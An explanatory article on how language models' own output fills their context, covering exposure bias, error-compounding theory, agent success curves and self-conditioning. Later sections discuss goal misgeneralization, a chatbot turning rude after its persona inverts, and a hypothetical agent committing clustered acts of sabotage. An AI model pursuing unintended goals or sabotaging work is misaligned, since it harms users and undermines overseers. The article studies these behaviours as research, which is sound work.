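# Self-generated contexts and autoregressive drift in language models

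## How a model's output becomes its own input

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, software samples one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Everything the model writes therefore becomes part of its input. Self-generated context is the part of the input that the model, or another model in the same loop, wrote. In a long answer or an agent run lasting hours, it can be much longer than the text a person typed. Drift is a change in the model's behaviour within one context while its weights stay the same.

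The arithmetic behind this loop is the chain rule of probability. For a sequence x of T tokens,

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it (its prefix). This holds for any distribution over sequences, so a sufficiently expressive next-token predictor can represent any distribution over text, as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Autoregressive generation samples the tokens one at a time from left to right, each given its prefix.

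Suppose a user types "What is the capital of Australia?", which is seven tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. The model answers "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney."

| Position | Prefix from the user | Prefix from the model | Token sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 tokens | none | The |
| 9 | 7 tokens | The | capital |
| 10 | 7 tokens | The capital | is |
| 11 | 7 tokens | The capital is | Canberra |
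| 12 | 7 tokens | The capital is Canberra | , |
| 13 | 7 tokens | The capital is Canberra, | not |
| 14 | 7 tokens | The capital is Canberra, not | Sydney |
| 15 | 7 tokens | The capital is Canberra, not Sydney | . |

Only the first token of the answer depends on the user's words alone. By the full stop, the model has written half of the prefix. Suppose the model gives "Sydney" a 4 per cent chance at position 11. In one answer out of 25, it will then continue from "The capital is Sydney". Later tokens can retract the mistake, but plain sampling never deletes tokens, so the mistake stays in the prefix. Whether such mistakes accumulate over thousands of tokens depends on assumptions that need their own mathematical treatment.

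### Which prefixes training covers

Developers train a model in stages, and the stages differ in who wrote the prefixes. In pretraining the model works through web pages, books and code. At every position it receives the tokens that really came before in the document, and training raises the probability of the token that really came next. Bachmann and Nagarajan write the objective, for a prompt p and a response r drawn from data D, as the maximization of

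$$\mathbb{E}_{(p,r)\sim D}\left[\sum_i \log p_\theta(r_i \mid p, r_{<i})\right]$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and r_{<i} for the data's own response up to position i. The name for this is teacher forcing. If the model would have guessed wrongly at one position, the next position still starts from the correct token.

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual next stage, applies the same procedure to demonstrations of good answers written by people or other models. The prefixes are therefore still off-policy, meaning that the model being trained did not produce them. For agents (models that call tools such as a terminal or a search engine), a demonstration is a whole run, including the tool results. The standard recipe, as both *ACC* (2026) and *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) describe it, keeps the tool results in the context but trains the model to predict only the reasoning and the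 commands. These results come from the demonstrator's commands, which may be better chosen than the model's would have been.

With reinforcement learning, the training prefixes become on-policy, meaning they are sampled from the model itself. The model produces an answer or a full run, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. *GRAFT* (2026), a paper on planning sequences of tool calls, says the point of on-policy training is to expose the model to the states that its own choices lead to. On-policy distillation has a similar effect, with the model generating the text and a teacher model supplying a target for every token. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes the gain over older distillation as a change in the distribution of prefixes that receive supervision.

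Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own text only within the tasks, tools and lengths that the developer chose. If the longest training episode had 200 turns, no stage of training produced the kind of prefix that exists at turn 2,000.

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training a model on prefixes from data and having it generate from prefixes it wrote itself. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes it as covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) gives an example from question answering across languages. An early deviation, such as a slip into the wrong language or poor use of the retrieved evidence, shifts every later context, so fitting the reference prefixes better does not necessarily lead to better answers.

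Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, questioned how much harm the mismatch does. He argued that teacher forcing follows from the chain rule once the aim is to maximize the likelihood of the data. A model with enough capacity could match the training distribution this way, and its own prefixes would then look like the data's. On his account, exposure bias is a failure to generalize, measured by some standard other than likelihood that critics usually leave implicit. He added that studies looking for explicit effects had found nothing significant. He was writing about recurrent networks and short texts, which limits how far his scepticism applies to a run of 100,000 tokens. But he was still right that the harm has to be measured, even though the mismatch exists by construction.

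Some failures in generated text have causes other than exposure bias. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a simple path-finding puzzle in which teacher forcing itself fails. Because the prefix already contains part of the correct path, the model can fit each later step by looking up a single edge of the graph, and it never learns the hard first step. The model then predicts badly even on prefixes from its training distribution.

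### Who writes the context

Once a model has written 2,000 tokens in reply to a 50-token prompt, about 98 per cent of its input is its own text. The same happens in a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action, though a user may never read it.

At each turn of an agent loop, the model writes some reasoning and a command, the environment returns a result, and the software appends all of it to the context. Tool results usually make up most of this text. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that tool output accounted for about 84 per cent of an average turn in preliminary runs of SWE-agent, an open-source programming agent. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it accounted for over 85 per cent of content tokens by the end of a run in search agents built on Qwen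 models. In some systems, the model's own reasoning takes up more of the context than tool output does. In *SHERLOC* (2026), a system that finds the faulty part of a code base, a reasoning model used an average of 19,500 tokens for its own reasoning, compared with 9,000 for tool output and 4,500 for input messages.

Token counts also understate how much the model shapes an agent's context, because its commands determine which files and pages come back. Zhang and colleagues found that the models they studied gave much less attention weight to tool results than to their own reasoning, and that the weight on results fell sharply outside the most recent turns.

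To save money and space, agent software often replaces old tool results with a short placeholder but keeps the model's reasoning and commands. Lindenbauer and colleagues kept the last ten results in their main experiments. In a run of 50 turns of equal length, with tool results making up 84 per cent of each turn as they reported, that rule would raise the model's own share of the context from 16 per cent to nearly half, not counting prompts and placeholders. The other common method is to have a model summarize the older turns, so that even the record of what the tools returned becomes model-written text.

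Conversations between models are the most extreme case, because everything after the opening instruction is model output and no person is there to change the subject. In a self-play transcript, where every speaker is an instance of the same model, each instance receives about half of the conversation labelled as its own turns and the other half in the position normally used for a user's messages.

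### Why "out of distribution" is hard to pin down

When a model is trained on a large part of the web, it is hard to check whether these contexts are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The training mixture is usually opaque, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so nobody outside the developer can state exactly what it covers. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) also notes that there is no agreed statistical model of natural language to measure distance against. And the shift may be in the goal or the interaction protocol while the individual sentences stay ordinary.

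Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided this problem by training a 25-million-parameter model from scratch on simple synthetic stories that should contain no typing errors, so that any typo would be new to it. They then counted active features inside the network with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits internal activity into separable components. With a typo in every word, nearly 30 per cent more features became active on average. In a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5 per cent of the words of a multiple-choice test cut accuracy from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent, although the web is full of typos. Some of that loss may have occurred because the typos made the questions harder to decipher. Still, the presence of similar text in the training data is only weak evidence that a model will handle an input well.

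A model's own output can be highly probable under the model and still resemble nothing in the training data, because sampling draws from the model's distribution, which only approximates the data's. Schmidt cites the finding that neural text generators give significant probability to loops such as "I dont know. I dont know." The usual test of a language model, its likelihood on held-out human text, does little to expose this problem. Assigning probability to a sensible sentence absent from the test set lowers the model's score as much as assigning the same probability to a malformed one. So the high probability a model assigns to its own transcript is no evidence that the transcript resembles its training data. A transcript can also be unfamiliar because of its length. In a record of 300 commands by one agent, each line may be of a kind that appears thousands of times in the training data,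 while no document there looks like the whole record.

### Losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal

In situations its training didn't cover, a system may stop doing anything sensible, which is called capability failure. In goal misgeneralization, the system remains skilled but pursues an unintended goal that matched the intended one during training.

In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still playing skilfully. The intended objective was to reach the coin, but the behavioural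 objective, which the agent's conduct appeared to optimize, was to move right. In their conference slides, the researchers also showed, for comparison, a capability failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's image of the level.

There was nothing wrong with the reward in CoinRun. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the case to distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what the designers want. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels added enough variety to greatly reduce the problem.

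Success rates alone can mislead here. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, reports that a standard agent collected the displaced coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent, since coins often lie along the agent's route. Langosco and colleagues therefore proposed a formal test of whether a run that earns little reward is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by a policy that optimizes nothing. The test worked in a small grid world, but they concede that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Nobody can compute it for a language model, so whether a model is pursuing a goal has to be judged from its behaviour.

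The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its world and a learned notion of reward. Improving the world model should reduce capability failures, but if the notion of reward is biased, it also makes the agent better at achieving the wrong goal.

In an early example from DeepMind, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) prompted the language model Gopher with ten worked dialogues. In each, the model asked the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression such as x + y − 3. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns. When an expression had no unknowns, it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

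Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization, and Gopher could still do the sums. But the "training" was ten examples in the context, each of which contained a question, and a model that was only continuing the pattern would have behaved the same way. Whenever a model's earlier text shows the behaviour being studied, imitation of the context is another possible explanation.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the research paper behind that post, describes a shift caused only by running an agent for longer. The agent was trained on 25-step episodes in a grid world with apples to collect, monsters to avoid and shields that destroy monsters. In 200-step episodes, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, an unfamiliar situation that its own earlier success had created.

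A language model far into its own output may be in a comparable position. According to one argument, unintended goals would show up there because training covered such contexts least. When a model's behaviour changes as its own text fills the context, it could be losing competence, imitating the context, or competently pursuing an unintended goal.

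## When small errors accumulate in theory, and when they do not

In the simplest model of error accumulation, a long output is a sequence of steps. A step can be a token, a line of a proof or one turn of an agent run. Each step succeeds with probability p regardless of what came before, and one failure ruins the whole output. The probability of getting through t steps is then

$$P(\text{success after } t \text{ steps}) = p^t$$

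Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives the length that the model completes with probability s:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 99 per cent of its steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, since ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69. At 99.9 per cent, that rises to about 693 steps.

In a March 2023 talk at New York University, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, drew a pessimistic conclusion from this kind of model. However small the error rate, p^t goes to zero as t grows, so he titled a slide "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He repeated the claim in a September 2025 seminar at the university, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

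*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) also draws an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. Once accuracy per step is high, small gains in it let a model finish much longer tasks. To have an even chance of finishing 8 steps, a model needs an accuracy of 91.7 per cent per step. It needs 95.8 per cent for 16 steps and 97.9 per cent for 32. Progress on a short test would therefore seem to slow while the length of task the model can finish kept doubling.

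Both readings assume that the model never recovers from a mistake and that its accuracy is constant, so that step 500 is as reliable as step 5 whatever the context contains by then. Sinha and colleagues assumed constant accuracy only for their derivation. In their experiments, accuracy per step fell as runs went on, partly because the models' earlier errors were in the context. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun conceded that treating errors as independent is a strong assumption.

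The assumption that a model cannot recover from an error is hard to defend when the model reasons in text. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that a model can write down a wrong estimate, notice the mistake and reach a correct answer. In that case, the probability of a wrong final answer rises and then falls within one output, which the formula does not allow.

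Applying the formula to single tokens also requires defining an error, which is usually hard in ordinary prose because most prefixes have many acceptable continuations. The formula fits better when one wrong step invalidates everything after it, as in a long sum done without checking.

### One mistake and the rest of the run

Research on imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying a demonstrator, gives a more careful account of the effects of a mistake. The most basic method is behaviour cloning, in which the learner trains on recorded demonstrations to predict the demonstrator's next action in a given situation. Teacher forcing is behaviour cloning applied to text, with the prefix as the situation and the next token as the action.

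Suppose that a run lasts T steps and each bad step costs 1. In situations that the demonstrator would have reached, the learner errs with probability e. Its first mistake may put it somewhere the demonstrations never went, where training guarantees nothing, so in the worst case every remaining step is bad too. A first mistake at step t costs up to T − t + 1, and the chance of one at that step is at most e. Summing over the steps gives

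$$\text{expected cost} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(T-t+1) = \frac{e\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

which is of order T²e. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner should expect up to 5 bad steps per run. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises that to about 20. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected cost would be Te, or 0.1 bad steps in 100.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the quadratic bound in 2010. They also showed that it can't be improved in general, even for an environment with only three states (recounted in Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*). The bound describes a worst case. In an environment where most mistakes are easy to undo, the total error may be close to Te.

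In 2011 Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, an algorithm that gets closer to the lower figure by changing the situations the learner trains on. The learner acts, and the demonstrator labels every situation the learner reaches with the action the demonstrator would have taken. The learner then trains on those labels, which include examples of what to do after a mistake. On-policy distillation works similarly.

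DAgger's guarantee depends on how well the demonstrator could recover from a mistake, a condition that summaries often omit. Foster and colleagues express it with a recoverability parameter μ, the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The expected loss is of order μTe. If a wrong action loses at most one step, then μ = 1 and the example gives 0.1. If one wrong action can ruin the run even when the demonstrator takes over, μ can be as large as T, and the expected loss is again of order T²e. A programming agent can reread a file it has misread, but if it deletes the only copy of a database, training on its own states can't teach it to recover the data.

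### Adding recovery

A chain with two states makes the role of recovery explicit. At each step the model is either on track or off track. From on track it goes off with probability a, and from off track it returns with probability b. In the long run the flow out of the on-track state equals the flow back into it, so the share of steps spent off track is

$$\pi_{\text{off}} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With an error rate of 0.01 and a recovery rate of 0.5, this comes to about 2 per cent. If the recovery rate is 0.05, it comes to about 17 per cent, because each excursion lasts 20 steps on average instead of two. The table gives the probability that a run which starts on track is off track at a given step, with the error rate fixed at 0.01.

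| Recovery rate | Step 10 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.05 | 7.7% | 16.6% | 16.7% |
| 0 | 9.6% | 63.4% | nearly 100% |

The damage levels off with any fixed recovery rate above zero. But at step 10, slow recovery looks much like no recovery, so short tests are poor evidence about which one a model has.

Correcting mistakes doesn't change the chance of a run without any. At an error rate of 0.01 per step, only 37 per cent of 100-step runs contain no mistake, even if the model corrects each one within two steps. Whether p^t applies therefore depends on how the task defines success. Only the final version matters for a proof that the model can revise before submitting, but every step matters for an agent that sends emails, because it can't recall a bad one.

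Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes testing whether the recovery chain or p^t better fits the success rates of systems that work with a verifier, such as the program that checks proofs in the formal language Lean. The verifier rejects invalid steps, so the system can back up and try again. If the chain fits better, LeCun's algebra would still be correct, but it would describe a model running without such a check. Miranda has not yet published any results.

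The chain is also limited because it assumes constant error and recovery rates. The error rate rises during a run if errors in the context make further errors more likely, and the recovery rate falls if a long detour makes the original task harder to return to. Either change can turn a small, stable share of bad steps into a growing one, and no theorem establishes whether the share stays stable or grows in a given language model.

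### When length does no harm

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues studied the error a learner has after training on the logarithmic loss, which is also the loss for next-token prediction. They found that, under certain conditions, this error does not depend on the length of the run.

Let ρ be the probability that the learner and demonstrator disagree at least once over a whole run, and let the run's total reward lie between 0 and R. The learner's expected reward is then at most Rρ below the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, ρ is the same whether measured on the demonstrator's runs or the learner's, because the two follow the same path until they first disagree. The bound therefore does not grow when the learner moves from training situations to its own.

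An error rate per step leaves ρ undetermined. Take e = 0.001 and runs of 100 steps, with a reward of 1 for each good step. If mistakes come one to a run, they affect 10 per cent of runs, and the loss could reach 10. If the same number of mistakes all fall in 0.1 per cent of runs, where every step is wrong, the loss is at most 0.1. The logarithmic loss bounds the share of runs with any mistake in them. With n demonstrations and a set Π of candidate policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, Foster and colleagues prove that

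$$J(\text{demonstrator}) - J(\text{learner}) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where J is expected total reward. The number of steps appears nowhere in it.

Several conditions stand behind this result:

- The set Π must contain the demonstrator's own policy, an assumption known as realizability.
- The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. With separate parameters for each step, log |Π| grows with T and the dependence on length returns.
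- The total reward must stay within a fixed range. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows linearly with length, which still improves on the quadratic bound.
- The demonstrator must be deterministic. When it acts at random and every step carries reward, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss small can grow with T².

The last condition matters for text, since people continue the same prefix in different ways. If a run is scored only once, as pass or fail at the end, the bound does not depend on T even for a random demonstrator. However, it shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

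In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run. Small tests on text generation had largely similar results, though they were more complicated. Foster and colleagues proved that, when steps share parameters, no method that queries the demonstrator during training can beat the offline result for every set of policies. They still expect DAgger-style training to help in practice, for reasons their assumptions leave out.

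The theorem also assumes that the demonstrations and the model's run have the same length, T, so it doesn't cover a model that runs for longer than the demonstrations it was trained on.

Realizability is the easiest condition to doubt, since no setting of a network's weights is likely to reproduce exactly the process that produced the web. When the best available model is still slightly wrong, theorists call the model class misspecified. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that, in this case, the error of a model trained by next-token prediction can exceed that of the best model in the class by a factor that grows at least in proportion to sequence length. Some improvement to the training objective may be possible, but according to the paper, any computationally efficient method is unlikely to do substantially better in the worst case. It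 is still partly open whether a learner that can consult the demonstrator during training could escape a related barrier.

This too is a worst-case result, and natural text may be far from the worst case. But together with Foster and colleagues' theorem, it shifts the dispute to how imperfect the model class is. Length need not amplify errors if the class is perfect and there are enough demonstrations, but it can if the class is imperfect. Nobody knows how imperfect a large transformer is in the relevant sense.

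Schmidt's defence of teacher forcing also assumes that the model class is rich enough. Proposed cures for exposure bias, such as scheduled sampling, which mixes the model's own predictions into its training prefixes, also improve likelihood on held-out text. Schmidt concluded that these methods may work as regularization, which stops the model from fitting its training data too closely, so a better score does not prove that exposure bias was the problem. He also distinguished tasks by how much the input constrains the output. A translation system can look back at the source sentence at every word, so its own earlier words matter less than they do in free composition. In the two-state chain, the source sentence helps the model recover from errors.

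### Success rates of agents on longer tasks

Data on agents offer a rough check of these models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each task takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard fits the results about as well as the more complex curve that METR used. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, and he measured it per minute of human working time. If it is constant, success declines exponentially:

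$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The formula is p^t with minutes of human work in place of steps, so doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The model predicts that an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, METR estimated 59 minutes at 50 per cent and 15 minutes at 80 per cent, which is a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered that close enough to the prediction, given the noise.

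He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. Their success rate was about 50 per cent on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6 per cent on 12-hour tasks, but they actually completed more than 20 per cent of those.

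Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with Weibull curves, which add a shape parameter k to the exponential. The hazard is constant at k = 1, rises for k above 1 and falls for k below it. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, with values clustering around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. The value of k makes a large difference for tasks much longer or shorter than the half-life. On tasks four times as long as the half-life, a constant hazard gives a 6 per cent success rate and k = 0.6 gives 20 per cent. On tasks a quarter as long as the half-life, the rates are 84 and 74 per cent.

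A falling hazard could mean that an agent becomes more reliable the further it gets into a task, which is the opposite of accumulating error. It could also arise because each point on the curve comes from different tasks, which differ in difficulty as well as length. Ord had raised this second possibility himself in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Suppose that the hazard is constant within every task, but half the tasks have a half-life of 20 minutes and the other half 180 minutes. Average success is then 46 per cent at one hour and 32 per cent at two hours. If the average hazard were constant, success at two hours would be only 21 per cent. Nearly all the successes at two hours are on the easier tasks, so the average hazard falls although no agent has become more reliable.

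Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like the falling-hazard ones fitted to METR's data are equally compatible with a constant or rising hazard within each task. No amount of single-run data can therefore determine whether the hazard within a task falls, stays constant or rises.

Repeated runs of the same task give more information about how the hazard changes within it. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a task of length t is as likely as succeeding once at a task of length 2t, so the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by exactly one doubling of task length. A smaller shift points to a rising hazard and a larger one to a falling hazard, though Zhao's test has strict criteria for evidence in either direction.

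In METR's run-by-run records, Zhao found no model with a clearly falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, Zhao found evidence against a falling hazard for all five frontier models, even when comparing only runs launched in separate batches. The newer release allowed that comparison for five frontier models, and Zhao found evidence against a falling hazard for three of them. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only tasks with directly measured human times, there was no such evidence for any of the ten frontier models in the newer release.

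The preprint's conclusions depend on the strong assumptions that runs of one task are independent given its difficulty, that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that the single-run curve has a particular form. Interpreting the result as a change during a run also requires assuming that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task extended by another hour. METR's data can't be used to test this, because each task has only one length. If tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people, the same pattern would appear without any build-up of errors. Zhao recommends running agents on nested portions of the same task and inserting errors along the way. Until someone does this at scale, the success curves are weak evidence for or against accumulation.

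### Departures without a direction

All of this theory measures how far a learner departs from a demonstrator, or whether it completes a task. In the T²e bound, each bad step adds 1 to the total, whatever the learner does during that step. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun could therefore receive the same score as an agent that walked into a wall for the rest of the level. The two-state chain likewise has only one off-track state, which would have to cover garbled text, a faithful copy of an earlier mistake, and skilled work towards the wrong goal.

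Such theory can therefore describe how often a model leaves the demonstrated path and how long it stays away, but not how likely the departure is to serve a goal. Estimating that likelihood requires a hypothesis about what a model does by default when its context no longer resembles its training data.

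## Why unintended goals might appear in text the model wrote itself

A next-token predictor learns from text that people wrote, and what comes next in such text often depends on who is writing. Two spelling mistakes in a first paragraph make a third more likely, because they suggest that the writer is careless. A model that has learned this pattern will also apply it to its own output, even though the mistakes there came from sampling and are not evidence about any writer. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, analyzes what follows when a model both predicts and acts.

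### Taking one's own choices as evidence

Their smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trains on recordings of the expert. The prize is in each box equally often, and the recordings don't show where it is until the expert opens a box. The model correctly learns that, in the recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and the opened box always contains the prize.

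When the model has to choose a box, it picks one at random, following the statistics it learned. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because every opened box in the recordings held one. The correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

The error lies in how the model updates on its own choice. Let θ be the hidden fact (where the prize is), a the action and o the outcome. Bayes' rule gives the probability of θ after seeing an action:

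$$P(\theta \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

This is conditioning, and it is correct for the expert, whose choice depended on θ. The model chose without knowing θ, so its action is an intervention, written do(a), and carries no information about θ:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta)$$

The outcome is evidence in both cases. Once the box is open, the two calculations are

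$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

They differ only in the factor P(a | θ), which counts the choice itself as evidence.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines, or arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert picks the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose a model imitating this expert picks arm 3 and wins nothing. If the model conditions on its choice, the probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20 to 33 per cent, because the expert is six times as likely to pick an arm if it is best, while a missing payout is only three times as likely if it is not. If the model treats the choice as an intervention, only the missing payout counts as evidence,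 and the probability falls to 8 per cent.

In one of their three 20-round runs with conditioning, the model chose arm 3 in 19 rounds, although arm 1 was best. Another run settled mostly on arm 2, and the third found arm 1. All three runs with interventions were choosing mainly arm 1 by the last five rounds. Six short runs are more an illustration than an experiment. Still, an observer of the arm-3 run would think the model preferred arm 3, even though its training had favoured no arm over any other.

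In language, θ is whatever the people who wrote the training text knew or intended that the model can't see. The report opens with an invented exchange in which a fast-food chatbot announces cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that the menu is tacos, and announces cheeseburgers again when the customer next asks. The chatbot's guess is now part of the context and counts as much as what the customer knows. According to Ortega and colleagues, the harm is small when outside observations settle the hidden question. For example, an agent can learn a good deal about its code from a failed software test, whatever it has written about that code. A model reasoning alone for thousands of tokens receives no such observation.

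A larger network or more data would not remove this bias. The proposed remedy is to let the model act, have an expert who knows θ show what they would have done at that point, and train on the probability the model gave the expert's action. This resembles DAgger, but Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger's advantage shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the expert, whereas the bias from hidden information remains however good the model becomes. Recordings can't supply the expert's corrections, because the rest of a recording no longer applies once the model's choice differs from the recorded one.

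The analysis of language concerns pre-trained models. Chat models now receive markers that show which turns are their own, and reinforcement learning trains them on contexts they wrote. Either could teach a network to treat its own turns as weaker evidence about an author, but the theory isn't enough to determine whether this happens.

### One error, two errors

A small example shows how much a model could infer from its own mistakes. Suppose that the training text comes from two kinds of author. Careful authors wrote 98 per cent of it and make an error in 2 per cent of their steps. Careless authors wrote the other 2 per cent and make an error in half of their steps. A model that has learned these proportions starts a new text and happens to sample an error at the first step. The probability that the author is careless becomes

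$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.0100}{0.0296} \approx 34\%$$

| Errors sampled in a row | Probability of a careless author | Probability that the next step is an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3% |
| 1 | 34% | 18% |
| 2 | 93% | 47% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 50% |

This is one possible mechanism for self-conditioning, the rise in a model's error rate when its context contains its own earlier errors. An error is also stronger evidence than a correct step. It multiplies the odds that the author is careless by 25, while a correct step only roughly halves them, so it takes five correct steps to undo one error.

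It would be easy to conclude that errors must therefore multiply over a long text, but they don't. The first step is an error in 2.96 per cent of runs, which raises the probability of a careless author to 33.8 per cent. In the other 97.04 per cent, the probability falls to 1.03 per cent. The average over all runs is

$$0.0296 \times 33.8\% + 0.9704 \times 1.03\% = 2\%$$

This is where it started. The same holds for any set of authors, provided that the model samples each token x from the same probabilities that it uses to update:

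$$\sum_x P(x)\,P(\theta \mid x) = \sum_x P(x \mid \theta)\,P(\theta) = P(\theta)$$

A predictor that meets this condition and matches its data is calibrated, and the average remains 2 per cent from step 1 to step 1,000. Sampling token by token from such a predictor gives the same distribution of texts as picking one author at the start and letting that author write everything. Over 100 steps, 98 per cent of runs will contain two errors on average and 2 per cent will contain about 50, for an overall mean of 2.96 errors per run.

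If the model treated its own errors as interventions, it would still average 2.96 errors per run, but the errors would be spread evenly. About 5 per cent of runs would contain no errors, compared with 13 per cent when the model conditions on its errors. Conditioning on its own samples makes a calibrated model's errors cluster in some runs without making them more frequent overall. This is arguably the right behaviour in free composition, since it gives a text one consistent author.

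Clustering can still matter for safety. Fifty small acts of sabotage in one agent run may do more damage than 50 scattered over many runs. Clustering also makes striking transcripts poor evidence of drift. Someone who searches thousands of runs for the worst one will find a run where each error seems to cause the next, even if the average error rate stays flat.

The result applies only to stretches of text that the model writes entirely itself. Tool outputs come from outside the model, and if the model's predictions about the world are wrong, the average can rise or fall.

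### What could make the average rise

The most mundane possibility is that the model is worse at the task than the authors it learned from. Suppose that it errs at the first step in 5 per cent of runs because the work is hard for it, but still treats each error as if one of those authors had made it. The probability it assigns to a careless author, averaged over runs, then rises from 2 to 2.7 per cent after one step, and keeps rising for as long as the model makes more errors than it predicts. The model would become increasingly careless without pursuing any goal.

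Other accounts replace the two authors with characters. This vocabulary comes from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, which describes a language model as a simulator of the processes that produce text. On this view, the characters in the text can have goals even if the simulator has none. Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, restates the idea by describing the model as a weighted mixture of characters, whose weights shift in a roughly Bayesian way as the text grows.

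The title refers to Luigi, a hero of Nintendo's video games, and Waluigi, his villainous double. Nardo argues that the mixture is lopsided. Describing a polite, honest assistant also makes its opposite more probable, because rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them and heroes tend to come with antagonists. Once the text has specified a character's traits, reversing them takes little extra information.

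A villain can pretend to be polite, so polite text is little evidence that a character isn't a villain. But one villainous line rules out a sincere hero, who would have no reason to write it. Nardo therefore conjectured that chatbots would turn into their opposites if a conversation went on long enough, and cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose published conversations in early 2023 turned rude and, on Nardo's reading, never turned polite again. But people had collected those conversations because the chatbot behaved badly in them, so they are weak evidence of how often this happened or whether it could be reversed.

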